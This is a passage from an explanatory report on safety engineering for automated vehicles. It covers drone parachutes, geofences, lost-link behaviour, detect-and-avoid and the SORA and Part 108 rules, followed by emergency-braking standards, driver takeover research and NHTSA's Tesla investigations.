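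Whether a drone can keep flying after a motor failure depends on how many propellers it has. The 2-kilogram quadcopter described at the start has four propellers supplying 5 newtons each. If one stops, the opposite propeller has to slow almost to nothing, or the drone will flip over. The remaining two must then supply about 10 newtons each. Both turn in the same direction, so nothing cancels their twisting effect and the drone spins continuously. Researchers have flown laboratory quadcopters in this state, but the spinning makes it harder to find a landing site with cameras. Hovering also takes about 40 per cent more power, because the power a propeller needs rises faster than its thrust. A drone with eight propellers has enough spare thrust to lose one and keep its heading.

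### How low a parachute can open

A drone that loses all thrust at 60 metres hits the ground after √(2 × 60/9.8) = 3.5 seconds, at 34 metres per second (77 miles an hour), ignoring air resistance. A 20-kilogram drone would land with about 11,800 joules of kinetic energy. A parachute that slows its descent to 5 metres per second would reduce that to 250 joules.

The parachute can help only if it opens in time. The drone falls freely while the system detects the failure and the canopy fills, and then needs more height to slow down. The table is based on the assumptions that the canopy takes one second to open, has no effect until then, and afterwards slows the drone at 30 metres per second squared.

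| Time to detect the failure | Height lost before the canopy opens | Speed at that point | Minimum height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 7 m | 12 m/s | 9 m |
| 0.5 s | 11 m | 15 m/s | 14 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 20 m/s | 26 m |
| 1.5 s | 31 m | 25 m/s | 40 m |
| 2 s | 44 m | 29 m/s | 58 m |

If a drone starts falling at 60 metres and its remote pilot takes two seconds to notice and press the parachute button, there are 2 metres to spare. An automatic trigger is much better, but even one that reacts in half a second cannot save a drone hovering at 10 metres to lower a parcel. A parachute therefore protects the drone while it cruises but not while it delivers the parcel.

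In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones cut their own motors because of a false altitude reading. They were high enough for a fast parachute to work, provided that its trigger did not use the same reading. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) states that, for a parachute to be credited in a risk assessment, no single failure should both cause the loss of control and make the parachute less effective.

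ASTM F3322 is the usual standard for parachutes on small drones. It requires an automatic trigger, a separate manual one and a device that stops the propellers, which could otherwise cut or tangle the parachute's lines. Testers make the drone fail in a hover and in forward flight, and check that the parachute opens.

A typical test campaign consists of about 45 parachute deployments. If all 45 succeed, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 6.4 per cent. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 deployments without a failure. A pass is good evidence that the design works, but not that it is extremely reliable.

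### When a parachute opens by mistake

Suppose a parachute landing is a tenth as likely to kill someone as a free fall. The parachute should then deploy once the probability of a free fall exceeds 10 per cent. This threshold is far higher than the one for a car's brakes, because a needless stop in a car often does no harm, while a needless parachute deployment always brings the drone down on whatever is below.

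If such a drone falls once in 1,000 hours and its parachute never opens by mistake, the parachute removes 90 per cent of the risk to people below. If the parachute opens by mistake once in 1,000 hours, it removes 80 per cent, and if it does so once every 111 hours, it removes none. These figures assume that the canopy always works. The system stops the propellers before it opens the parachute, so if the canopy tangles after a false alarm, the false alarm has caused a free fall. A canopy that drifts across a busy road could also cause a car crash.

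EASA requires that a malfunction of the parachute system, including an accidental opening, does not reduce the safety of the operation. It also counts an unplanned flight termination as a loss of control, even if the drone comes down inside its permitted area.

### Fences in the air

The drone's software enforces a geofence by comparing the drone's position with the boundary. The layout in EASA's guidance needs two geofences. The inner one surrounds the *flight geography*, where the drone flies normally. The outer one marks the limit of the *contingency volume*, where the drone should turn back or land safely. If the drone reaches the outer geofence, the crew or the software should start an emergency procedure, such as terminating the flight. A *ground risk buffer* around the whole area gives the drone somewhere to come down.

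The distances are calculated the same way as a car's stopping distance. A drone flying outwards at 20 metres per second, with a one-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, needs 70 metres to stop. With 5 metres added for position errors, the contingency volume should be at least 75 metres wide.

If the drone fails to stop and the software cuts the motors at a height of 60 metres, the drone falls for 3.5 seconds and travels another 70 metres outwards, ignoring air resistance. EASA's simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height, which here is 60 metres. Air resistance would shorten the 70-metre distance, though a strong wind might lengthen it again.

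A parachute softens the impact but enlarges the area where the drone could land. A drone descending at 5 metres per second takes 12 seconds to come down from 60 metres, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it 96 metres in that time. EASA therefore tells operators to recalculate the buffer if they add a parachute.

A geofence is only as accurate as the position it uses. If interference shifts the satellite position by 100 metres, the autopilot may fly the drone out of the area while the geofence software still registers it as inside. The outer fence needs its own position source and its own way of stopping the motors, or one fault can defeat both the autopilot and the fence.

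### Losing the control link

Drones often lose their radio link for a second or two behind a building, so a drone that returned home at every interruption would rarely complete a delivery. Drones usually continue or hover for a set time and, if the link is still down, follow a stored plan, such as returning home or flying to another landing site.

The waiting time has to come out of the energy reserve. The hypothetical drone in the battery example must turn back at 6.2 kilometres in still air. If it loses its link there and hovers for a minute before turning back, it runs out of usable energy about 900 metres short of home. The monitor should shorten the wait as the drone approaches its turn-back point, and skip it once the drone is there.

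A straight line home may cross a hill or a hospital helipad that the outward route avoided. Retracing the outward route takes more energy, but it keeps the drone over ground the operator has already assessed and lets air traffic controllers predict where it will go.

Losing the link is most serious when the remote pilot is also responsible for avoiding other aircraft, because one broken radio then removes both the pilot's control and the collision avoidance. The drone must either detect and avoid aircraft by itself or follow a lost-link route where crewed aircraft rarely fly. In a regional network failure, dozens of drones may also head for the same landing pad at once, a difficulty like the one Waymo's cars had in San Francisco.

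### Keeping away from other aircraft

*Detect-and-avoid* systems find other aircraft by radar, cameras, microphones or radio, since a drone has no pilot on board to see them. The easiest aircraft to find are those with ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts the aircraft's position. An aircraft that broadcasts nothing is *non-cooperative*, and the drone or a ground station has to find it with its own sensors.

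ASTM F3442 sets performance requirements for detect-and-avoid systems on smaller drones and leaves the choice of sensor to the maker. The drone should stay *well clear* of crewed aircraft, which means at least 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally or 250 feet (76 metres) vertically. The standard also uses a *risk ratio*, the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it. If 100 simulated encounters end in a near-collision without the system and 20 do with it, the ratio is 0.2. The number with the system includes any near-collisions that the avoidance manoeuvre causes.

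The Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) is a family of systems that decide what to do once the sensors have found another aircraft.

| System | For | What it predicts | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Airliners | Time to the closest approach, from the current closing speed | Orders a climb or descent about 15 to 35 seconds before |
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | A range of likely paths for both aircraft | When the expected cost of waiting exceeds that of an order |
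| ACAS Xu | Larger drones | The same, with turns as well as climbs and descents | Early enough to stay well clear, then again if a collision threatens |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | The same, with smaller separations | At shorter distances, to suit small drones |

The ACAS X versions do most of their computation before the flight. A computer goes through a grid of relative positions and speeds and calculates the expected penalty for each possible order, with a very large penalty for a near-collision and small ones for alerts and changes to an earlier order. In flight, the system looks up the order with the lowest expected penalty in the resulting table. This is close to the backward calculation of a safe set, except that it uses probabilities instead of guarding against every possible movement, as a worst-case method would.

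Suppose a drone and a helicopter are flying towards each other at a height of 120 metres, the drone at 20 metres per second and the helicopter at 60. The drone can descend at 5 metres per second, so it needs about 15 seconds to get 76 metres below the helicopter. Detection and decision take another 5 seconds, and in those 20 seconds the distance between the two aircraft shrinks by 1.6 kilometres. To stay well clear, the drone must detect the helicopter at least 2.2 kilometres away, which leaves about 600 metres between them when it finishes descending.

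Human observers on the ground can do this job too. EASA assumes that an observer cannot detect aircraft beyond about 3.7 kilometres, and wants a warning to reach the remote pilot in less than 15 seconds. If the delay in the example is 15 seconds instead of 5, the required distance grows to 3 kilometres, which is still within the observer's range. A jet approaching at twice the helicopter's speed would not leave enough time.

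### One delivery flight under Europe's SORA method

European operators of riskier drone flights usually apply for approval with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Version 2.5, which is included in EASA's guidance, took effect in late September 2025. According to *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026), from Finland's transport authority Traficom, the decision behind version 2.0 remains valid, so national authorities have managed the move to 2.5 themselves. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) set 31 March 2026 as the last day for new applications under the old version.

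The method's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Its target for mostly uncontrolled airspace is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours.

A hypothetical delivery drone is 2 metres across, weighs 20 kilograms and can reach 30 metres per second. It flies out of the operator's sight over a suburb with at most 1,500 people per square kilometre.

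1. **Ground risk.** A table combines size, top speed and population density. This drone falls in the column for up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second, and the suburb in the band below 5,000 people, which gives class 6. Flying slowly would not lower the class, because the table uses the fastest speed the drone can be commanded to fly.
2. **Shelter.** People spend at most about a tenth of their time outdoors, and a drone under 25 kilograms should not break through an ordinary roof. This takes off one point and leaves class 5. The operator cannot claim it over an outdoor crowd.
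3. **Parachute.** A parachute of medium robustness, which cuts the risk of death by about 90 per cent, takes off another point and leaves class 4.
4. **Air risk.** The classes run from ARC-a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever appear, to ARC-d. Suppose the flight starts in ARC-c, and the operator limits its area and hours enough for the authority to accept ARC-b.
5. **Avoidance.** ARC-b calls for a detect-and-avoid system of low robustness. Below 500 feet, EASA expects it to rely mostly on a rapid descent.
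6. **Assurance level.** A second table combines class 4 with ARC-b and gives SAIL III. The *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL) runs from I to VI and sets how much evidence the operator needs that the flight will stay under control.
7. **Containment.** The operator checks the area that a runaway drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 kilometres. If it averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and there is no outdoor crowd above 40,000 within a kilometre, low containment is enough.

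A parachute reduces how reliable the drone itself must be. EASA assumes that a drone of this class endangers 65 square metres of ground when it crashes. At 1,500 people per square kilometre, that area contains about 0.1 people on average, or 0.01 if only people outdoors are counted. To stay below one death per million flight hours, the drone may lose control at most once in 10,000 hours, which is the rate EASA associates with SAIL IV. A parachute that prevents nine deaths in ten allows ten times as many losses of control, which corresponds to SAIL III.

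| Parachute | Ground risk class | SAIL in ARC-b | SAIL in ARC-c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | IV | IV |
| Medium robustness | 4 | III | IV |
| High robustness | 3 | II | IV |

In ARC-c the parachute doesn't lower the assurance level, because the risk of hitting an aircraft already requires SAIL IV. An operator in that position should reduce the air risk first.

In ARC-b, lowering the SAIL greatly reduces the work needed for approval. At SAIL IV, EASA has to verify the drone's design, but at SAIL III the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. The operator must still show compliance with 16 safety objectives at SAIL III, down from 17, but many of them are less demanding. At SAIL II the number falls to 11, and the operator no longer has to show automatic protection against dangerous commands from the crew. A high-robustness parachute also needs EASA's verification, so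 choosing one means that EASA checks the parachute instead of the whole drone.

A lower assurance level can also make the containment requirement stricter. If there is an outdoor stadium crowd of 60,000 within a kilometre of the flight area, a SAIL IV drone of this size needs low containment, a SAIL III drone medium and a SAIL II drone high. The operator needs more evidence that the drone cannot reach the crowd because there is less evidence that it will stay under control.

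The method counts deaths but ignores injuries, which is one of its limits for deliveries. EASA cites an estimate that an impact with a 30 per cent chance of causing a serious injury has about a 10 per cent chance of killing. Since SORA treats most unprotected impacts as fatal, a parachute could earn the medium credit even if nearly one in three people hit by the drone were seriously hurt.

The method also sets its target per flight hour, so the number of accidents grows with the fleet. If 100 such drones each flew five hours a day and lost control once in 1,000 hours, one would come down out of control every two days. At one death per million hours, the fleet would cause a death about every five and a half years. Version 2.5 does not cover collisions between two drones, which EASA leaves to a future revision.

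### Flying out of sight in the United States

The FAA's Part 107 rule has governed commercial drones of up to 55 pounds since 2016. The FAA amended it in 2021 to allow some flights over people, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The rule normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, and an operator who wants to fly out of sight needs a waiver or an exemption, which the FAA grants case by case. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls this a patchwork that has allowed new uses but limited their scale.

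In April 2026, the FAA explained how it would use a newer kind of waiver, under Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026), the waiver can lift any regulation, and applicants do not have to show a public benefit. They must still show that the flights would not adversely affect safety or would be as safe as the rule requires. The FAA's examples include closed test sites and search and rescue.

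Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace this case-by-case system for routine flights. It would limit flights to 400 feet above the ground and drones to 1,320 pounds including the payload, 24 times the Part 107 weight limit (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

The proposed Part 108 would regulate software mainly by setting the performance it must achieve. Drones would have to identify themselves by radio and keep away from other aircraft. Unmanned Airspace reports that they would also have to detect non-cooperative aircraft in higher-risk areas. A companion rule, Part 146, would certify companies that supply automated data services, such as traffic management for drones. Operators would need cybersecurity procedures, and according to DLA Piper (2025), some staff would need security checks. A SORA application starts from the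 people and aircraft around a particular operation, whereas Part 108 would give operators more standardized conditions to meet.

### Who gives way

The most disputed part of Part 108 concerns right of way. As Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains, a Part 108 drone would have priority over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. It would have to give way if the other aircraft

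- broadcasts its position by ADS-B Out or an approved electronic conspicuity device, a simpler transmitter for the same purpose;
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports; or
- is over an area in the highest of the FAA's population categories.

The rule would therefore mostly affect low-flying aircraft without a transmitter, such as some older planes and gliders in the countryside. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments addressed right of way. Many commenters said that different rules in different places would cause confusion, and some objected to crewed aircraft ever having to yield to drones.

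Pilots have a physical reason to object, because they can hardly give way to a drone they cannot see. From one kilometre away, a drone 2 metres across looks as wide as a 1.4-millimetre dot at arm's length. If a plane flying at 60 metres per second and a drone flying at 20 head towards each other from that distance, they meet in 12.5 seconds.

One reply is that a pilot can regain priority by carrying a transmitter. Participants in the FAA's consultation suggested portable devices for aircraft without a built-in one, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened comments to ask about their performance and availability. A cheap portable transmitter would give the pilot priority and make the aircraft much easier for a drone to detect. But if the transmitter fails without the pilot noticing, the pilot will expect the drone to yield, while the drone's software, receiving no signal, may treat the drone as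 having priority. A safety layer should therefore make the drone avoid any aircraft it detects, even when the drone has the right of way.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Portable transmitters would only partly fill these gaps, because a pilot cannot tell from a broadcast position what the drone will do next.

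The final Part 108 rule is late. An executive order of June 2025 set a deadline for it, which DroneXL (2026) gives as 1 February 2026 and DLA Piper as 2 April. The FAA sent the rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents were not yet public. Congress set a separate deadline of 7 December 2026, and the rule was still under review on 3 December.

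Until the FAA publishes the final text, operators have to keep using waivers and exemptions, and designers cannot be sure where drones will have to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing. A sensor that can detect these aircraft adds weight and cost, but a drone that has one can give way to them under either version of the rule.

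## Meeting the rules for emergency braking and driver takeover

A robotaxi has to complete its fallback without a driver, but most cars with automation still have a driver. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), the driver is the primary controller, and the software overrides them just before a collision. Driver assistance at SAE Levels 1 and 2 continuously steers or controls the speed, with the driver as the backup controller. Many cars have both systems, so the driver and the software may have to correct each other, with their roles switching from one moment to the next.

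Regulators can test emergency braking by driving a car at a dummy and checking whether it stops. Rules for driver assistance are harder to write, because the result also depends on how quickly a person takes over.

### What the braking standards require

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) covers new cars and light trucks. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US government's online code of regulations, AEB has to work at speeds from 10 to 145 kilometres an hour (6 to 90 miles an hour) when a vehicle is ahead, and from 10 to 73 when a pedestrian is. It has to warn the driver and brake throughout those ranges, but it has to avoid contact altogether only in these tests:

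| What is ahead | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, driver does not brake | 10–80 | Day |
| Stopped car, driver brakes moderately | 70–100 | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver brakes | Day |
| Car 12 to 40 metres ahead that starts braking | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
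| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 | Day and dark |

In the child test, the parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres to the side of the test car's centreline, and the dummy moves at 1.4 metres per second, so it can come into view as little as 1.6 seconds before it reaches that line. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is then 22 metres away. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 9 metres per second squared, which the dry, high-grip test surface allows, the car needs 15 metres to stop. That leaves 7 metres, or about half a second, for the software to detect the child and decide to brake.

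In the tests at 100 kilometres an hour, a car braking at 9 metres per second squared has to start at least 1.5 seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle. A driver who swerves 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs only about 0.9 seconds, whatever the speed. Above roughly 58 kilometres an hour, AEB therefore has to brake while an attentive driver could still be planning to steer around the obstacle, and that driver would see the braking as a false alarm.

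The European Union, Japan and many other countries use UN Regulation 152 instead, which asks for less at high speed.

| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed at which AEB has to work | 60 km/h | 145 km/h for vehicles, 73 for pedestrians |
| Stopped car ahead | Avoid it up to about 40 km/h; above that, reduce the impact speed | Avoid it up to 80 km/h, or 100 if the driver brakes |
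| Pedestrian tests | Crossing the road, in daylight | Crossing, standing and walking along the lane, some in the dark |
| Off switch | Allowed, but it takes at least two deliberate actions | Forbidden, with a few exceptions such as police vehicles |
| Start | EU: all new cars from July 2024, with pedestrians and cyclists added in July 2026 | September 2029, which NHTSA proposes to move to 2031 |

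At 60 kilometres an hour, a car that meets the UN rule may still hit a stationary car at 35. Braking to that speed removes about two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy, but the car would fail the American test. F-16 pilots kept an off switch for their ground-collision system, and having the switch increased their trust in the system. The American standard doesn't let drivers switch off AEB, on the assumption that they would lose its protection, so drivers annoyed by false alarms have to put up with them.

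### Two tests for false alarms

FMVSS 127 has two false-activation tests, both at 80 kilometres an hour. In one, the car drives over a 25-millimetre-thick steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In each test, AEB may not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more to the driver's braking.

These tests can expose a crude fault, such as radar software that treats every metal surface as a vehicle, but they cannot show that false alarms are rare. A car that passed 20 runs could still brake for one plate in ten, while a fleet needs a rate millions of times lower. The tests also cover few of the situations that drivers complain about. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports that lorry drivers described false braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a bend.

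UN Regulation 152 relies more on reviewing the design. The maker must show the approval authority how the system avoids braking in situations where a driver would not expect a collision. A review can cover many more situations than a track test, but its value depends on how well the authority understands the maker's software.

### The argument over the American deadline

NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024. In November 2024 it made small changes that clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the child test (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). It turned down the industry's other requests. A later notice delayed the effective date of the changes (NHTSA, 2025).

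Carmakers object mainly to the test at 100 kilometres an hour. According to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*, they called it unrealistic and asked a court to overturn the rule. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025, at the government's request.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the headline of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, treats the extension as settled. The agency says that current systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high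 speed and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. In the notice that Land Line quotes, it also worries that manufacturers might be unable to certify some cars and therefore unable to sell them.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's objection that the same government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. Driverless cars show that the technology exists, but not that it is cheap enough for every car, since most robotaxis carry lidar and far more computing power than ordinary cars.

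NHTSA originally estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. If that is right, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths over the years the affected cars are on the road, minus any that makers prevent by acting voluntarily. The test results support more time for the hardest requirements, but they are a weaker reason to delay the daylight tests at city speeds, for which NHTSA could have kept the 2029 deadline.

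### Emergency braking on real roads

Cars with AEB may have more careful owners or cover fewer miles, so field studies cannot measure its effect by counting crashes alone. Researchers often compare crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead, which AEB should prevent, with crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which AEB is not expected to prevent. If cars without AEB have 100 crashes of each kind, and cars with AEB have 50 front crashes for every 100 rear ones, the estimated reduction in front crashes is 50 per cent.

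The largest recent study of this sort comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a data-sharing project between carmakers and NHTSA. Published in January 2025, it covered about 98 million vehicles and 21 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. AEB cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. It cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent.

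If AEB makes a car slightly more likely to be hit from behind, this method overstates the benefit, because the comparison group grows. If rear crashes rose by 10 per cent, for example, a true reduction of 45 per cent would look like 50, so most of the measured benefit would still be real.

Cicchino (2022), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, studied nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. But there was no measurable reduction on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 miles (80 kilometres) an hour or more, or when the car was turning. The tests in FMVSS 127 address darkness, but they do little about high speeds or turning, because the pedestrian tests go no faster than 65 kilometres an hour and the car always travels straight.

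### How long a driver needs to take over

AEB acts within a second or two and needs no action from the driver. A handover takes much longer. At 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second), a car covers 290 metres in ten seconds. The lidar in the earlier freeway example detected stationary objects 200 metres ahead, so when a ten-second handover begins, the car cannot yet detect everything it will reach before the handover ends. The software has to keep driving safely for the whole ten seconds.

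The average driver needs much less than that. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had practised.

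Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, which matters most to a safety designer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at motorway speed when there was no emergency. Drivers who had only been watching the road took a median of about 4.5 seconds, but the slowest took 26. Those who had been reading took a median of about 6 seconds, and the slowest took 21. At 29 metres per second, a driver who needs 21 seconds travels 435 metres further than one who needs 6. The lack of urgency probably lengthened these times, but a real handover request before a motorway exit may not feel urgent either.

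Takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, but regaining good control takes longer. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds, or more than a kilometre at freeway speed, to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

### Why watching the road is not enough

Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether attentive drivers would step in when driver assistance failed. On a test track, 76 people drove a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an obstacle in the lane, either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Twenty-one of the drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it, and some of them had their hands on the wheel. Reminders to keep their eyes on the road did not prevent these crashes.

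Many of those drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle and realised too late that it would not, when they had too little distance left. A camera can measure where a driver is looking but not what the driver expects the car to do. A torque sensor in the steering wheel provides even less information, since a hand resting on the wheel can be enough to pass its check. Driver monitoring is good at detecting someone who is asleep or looking at a phone, but the absence of a warning does not prove that the driver is ready to take over.

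### UN Regulation 171: the driver keeps watching

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems (Level 2). A 2025 amendment allows the system to start manoeuvres by itself on motorways, such as changing lanes to overtake, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road.

The system has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, it has to show a visual warning, then add sound or vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the system has to tell them to take direct control. As a last step, it brings the car to a controlled stop, which is called a "driver unavailability response". Drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings lose access to the assistance until they next restart the car.

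The regulation also bars makers from naming or advertising a system in a way that leads drivers to overestimate it. A camera cannot detect this overestimation, because a driver who believes the car drives itself may look at an obstacle and still not brake.

### UN Regulation 157: the driver may look away

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 automated lane keeping systems. They work only on motorways and similar roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The original speed limit was 60 kilometres an hour. Since January 2023, an amended version has allowed lane changes and speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour.

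The driver may stop watching the road but must stay awake, belted and in the seat. The system checks this using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. At least two of these signs must have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they haven't, the car warns the driver and, within another 15 seconds, issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over. It also issues one when the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the belt, when the system detects a fault, and before the car leaves its operational design domain.

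The takeover demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and must escalate within four seconds. Entertainment on the car's own screens switches off. If nobody takes over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in most cases no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally decelerating at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may stay in its lane, and under the amended version it may also be able to move to the shoulder.

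| Speed | Ten seconds' travel | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 65 mph | 290 m | 105 m | 395 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

When the system knows in advance that its domain will end, for instance at a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before that point even if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 kilometres an hour, it must do so at least 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if it brakes gently.

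At 65 miles an hour, the whole sequence takes about 17 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest drivers needed 21 and 26 seconds to take over, so their car would already have stopped, perhaps in a lane with moving traffic. The rule protects these drivers from hitting an obstacle, but traffic could still hit them from behind.

The car also has to handle emergencies by itself during those seconds. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation requires it to avoid a collision if the time to impact is longer than

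*v*<sub>rel</sub>/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the stopping-distance rule divided by the speed, with braking at 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, which is far too short for a handover.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring, so NHTSA mostly addresses driver monitoring after crashes, using its power to seek recalls for safety defects. Tesla is the main test case for this approach.

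NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in August 2021, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles parked on the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. NHTSA was concerned that the controls meant to keep drivers attentive were too weak for a system drivers could use so freely. Tesla told the agency that it disagreed with this analysis but would recall the cars voluntarily. A software update made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended use of automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

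In its closing summary of April 2024, NHTSA described 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. In 59 of the crashes it examined, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA blamed a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which fits the results of Victor and colleagues' experiment.

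At the same time, the agency opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. Cars had crashed after receiving the update, and owners had to consent to part of it and could easily reverse that part. A recurring weakness of remedies that add warnings is that a driver who has learned to trust the system may dismiss a stronger warning, and an outside tester cannot easily measure whether drivers heed it.

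### Full Self-Driving in sun glare and fog

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more capable Tesla system that also handles city streets, but it is still Level 2 in customers' cars. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how it performs in poor visibility, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras, and its "degradation detection" function is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for them and alert the driver. The function is a monitor, and the driver is its backup controller. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system alerted the driver only immediately before impact, if at all. In each case, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

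Even an attentive driver would have had trouble responding to an alarm that late. At 29 metres per second, an alert one second before impact leaves 29 metres, but the car travels 78 metres during the average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' review. The experiments show why an engineer should not count on drivers to react without the alert, even if Tesla can argue that they should not need it because they have to watch the road anyway. The same fog or glare also affects the driver's eyes.

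Tesla updated the function after the fatal crash. NHTSA concluded that the new version would have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes then under review. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The nine cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from them.

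In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3,203,754 cars. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this step means the agency has enough evidence to suspect a significant problem. An engineering analysis often comes before a recall, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective.

Jalopnik argues that Tesla should bring back radar, which fog and glare hardly affect. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, when Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. Radar can cause false braking, as the Paccar recall showed, but it would give the monitor evidence that does not depend on the cameras.

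### Red lights and redacted records

A second FSD investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that FSD had misread the lights and that Tesla had neither acknowledged nor fixed the problem. Tesla did not immediately comment, but it released a software update that week. Its website describes FSD as needing the driver's supervision.

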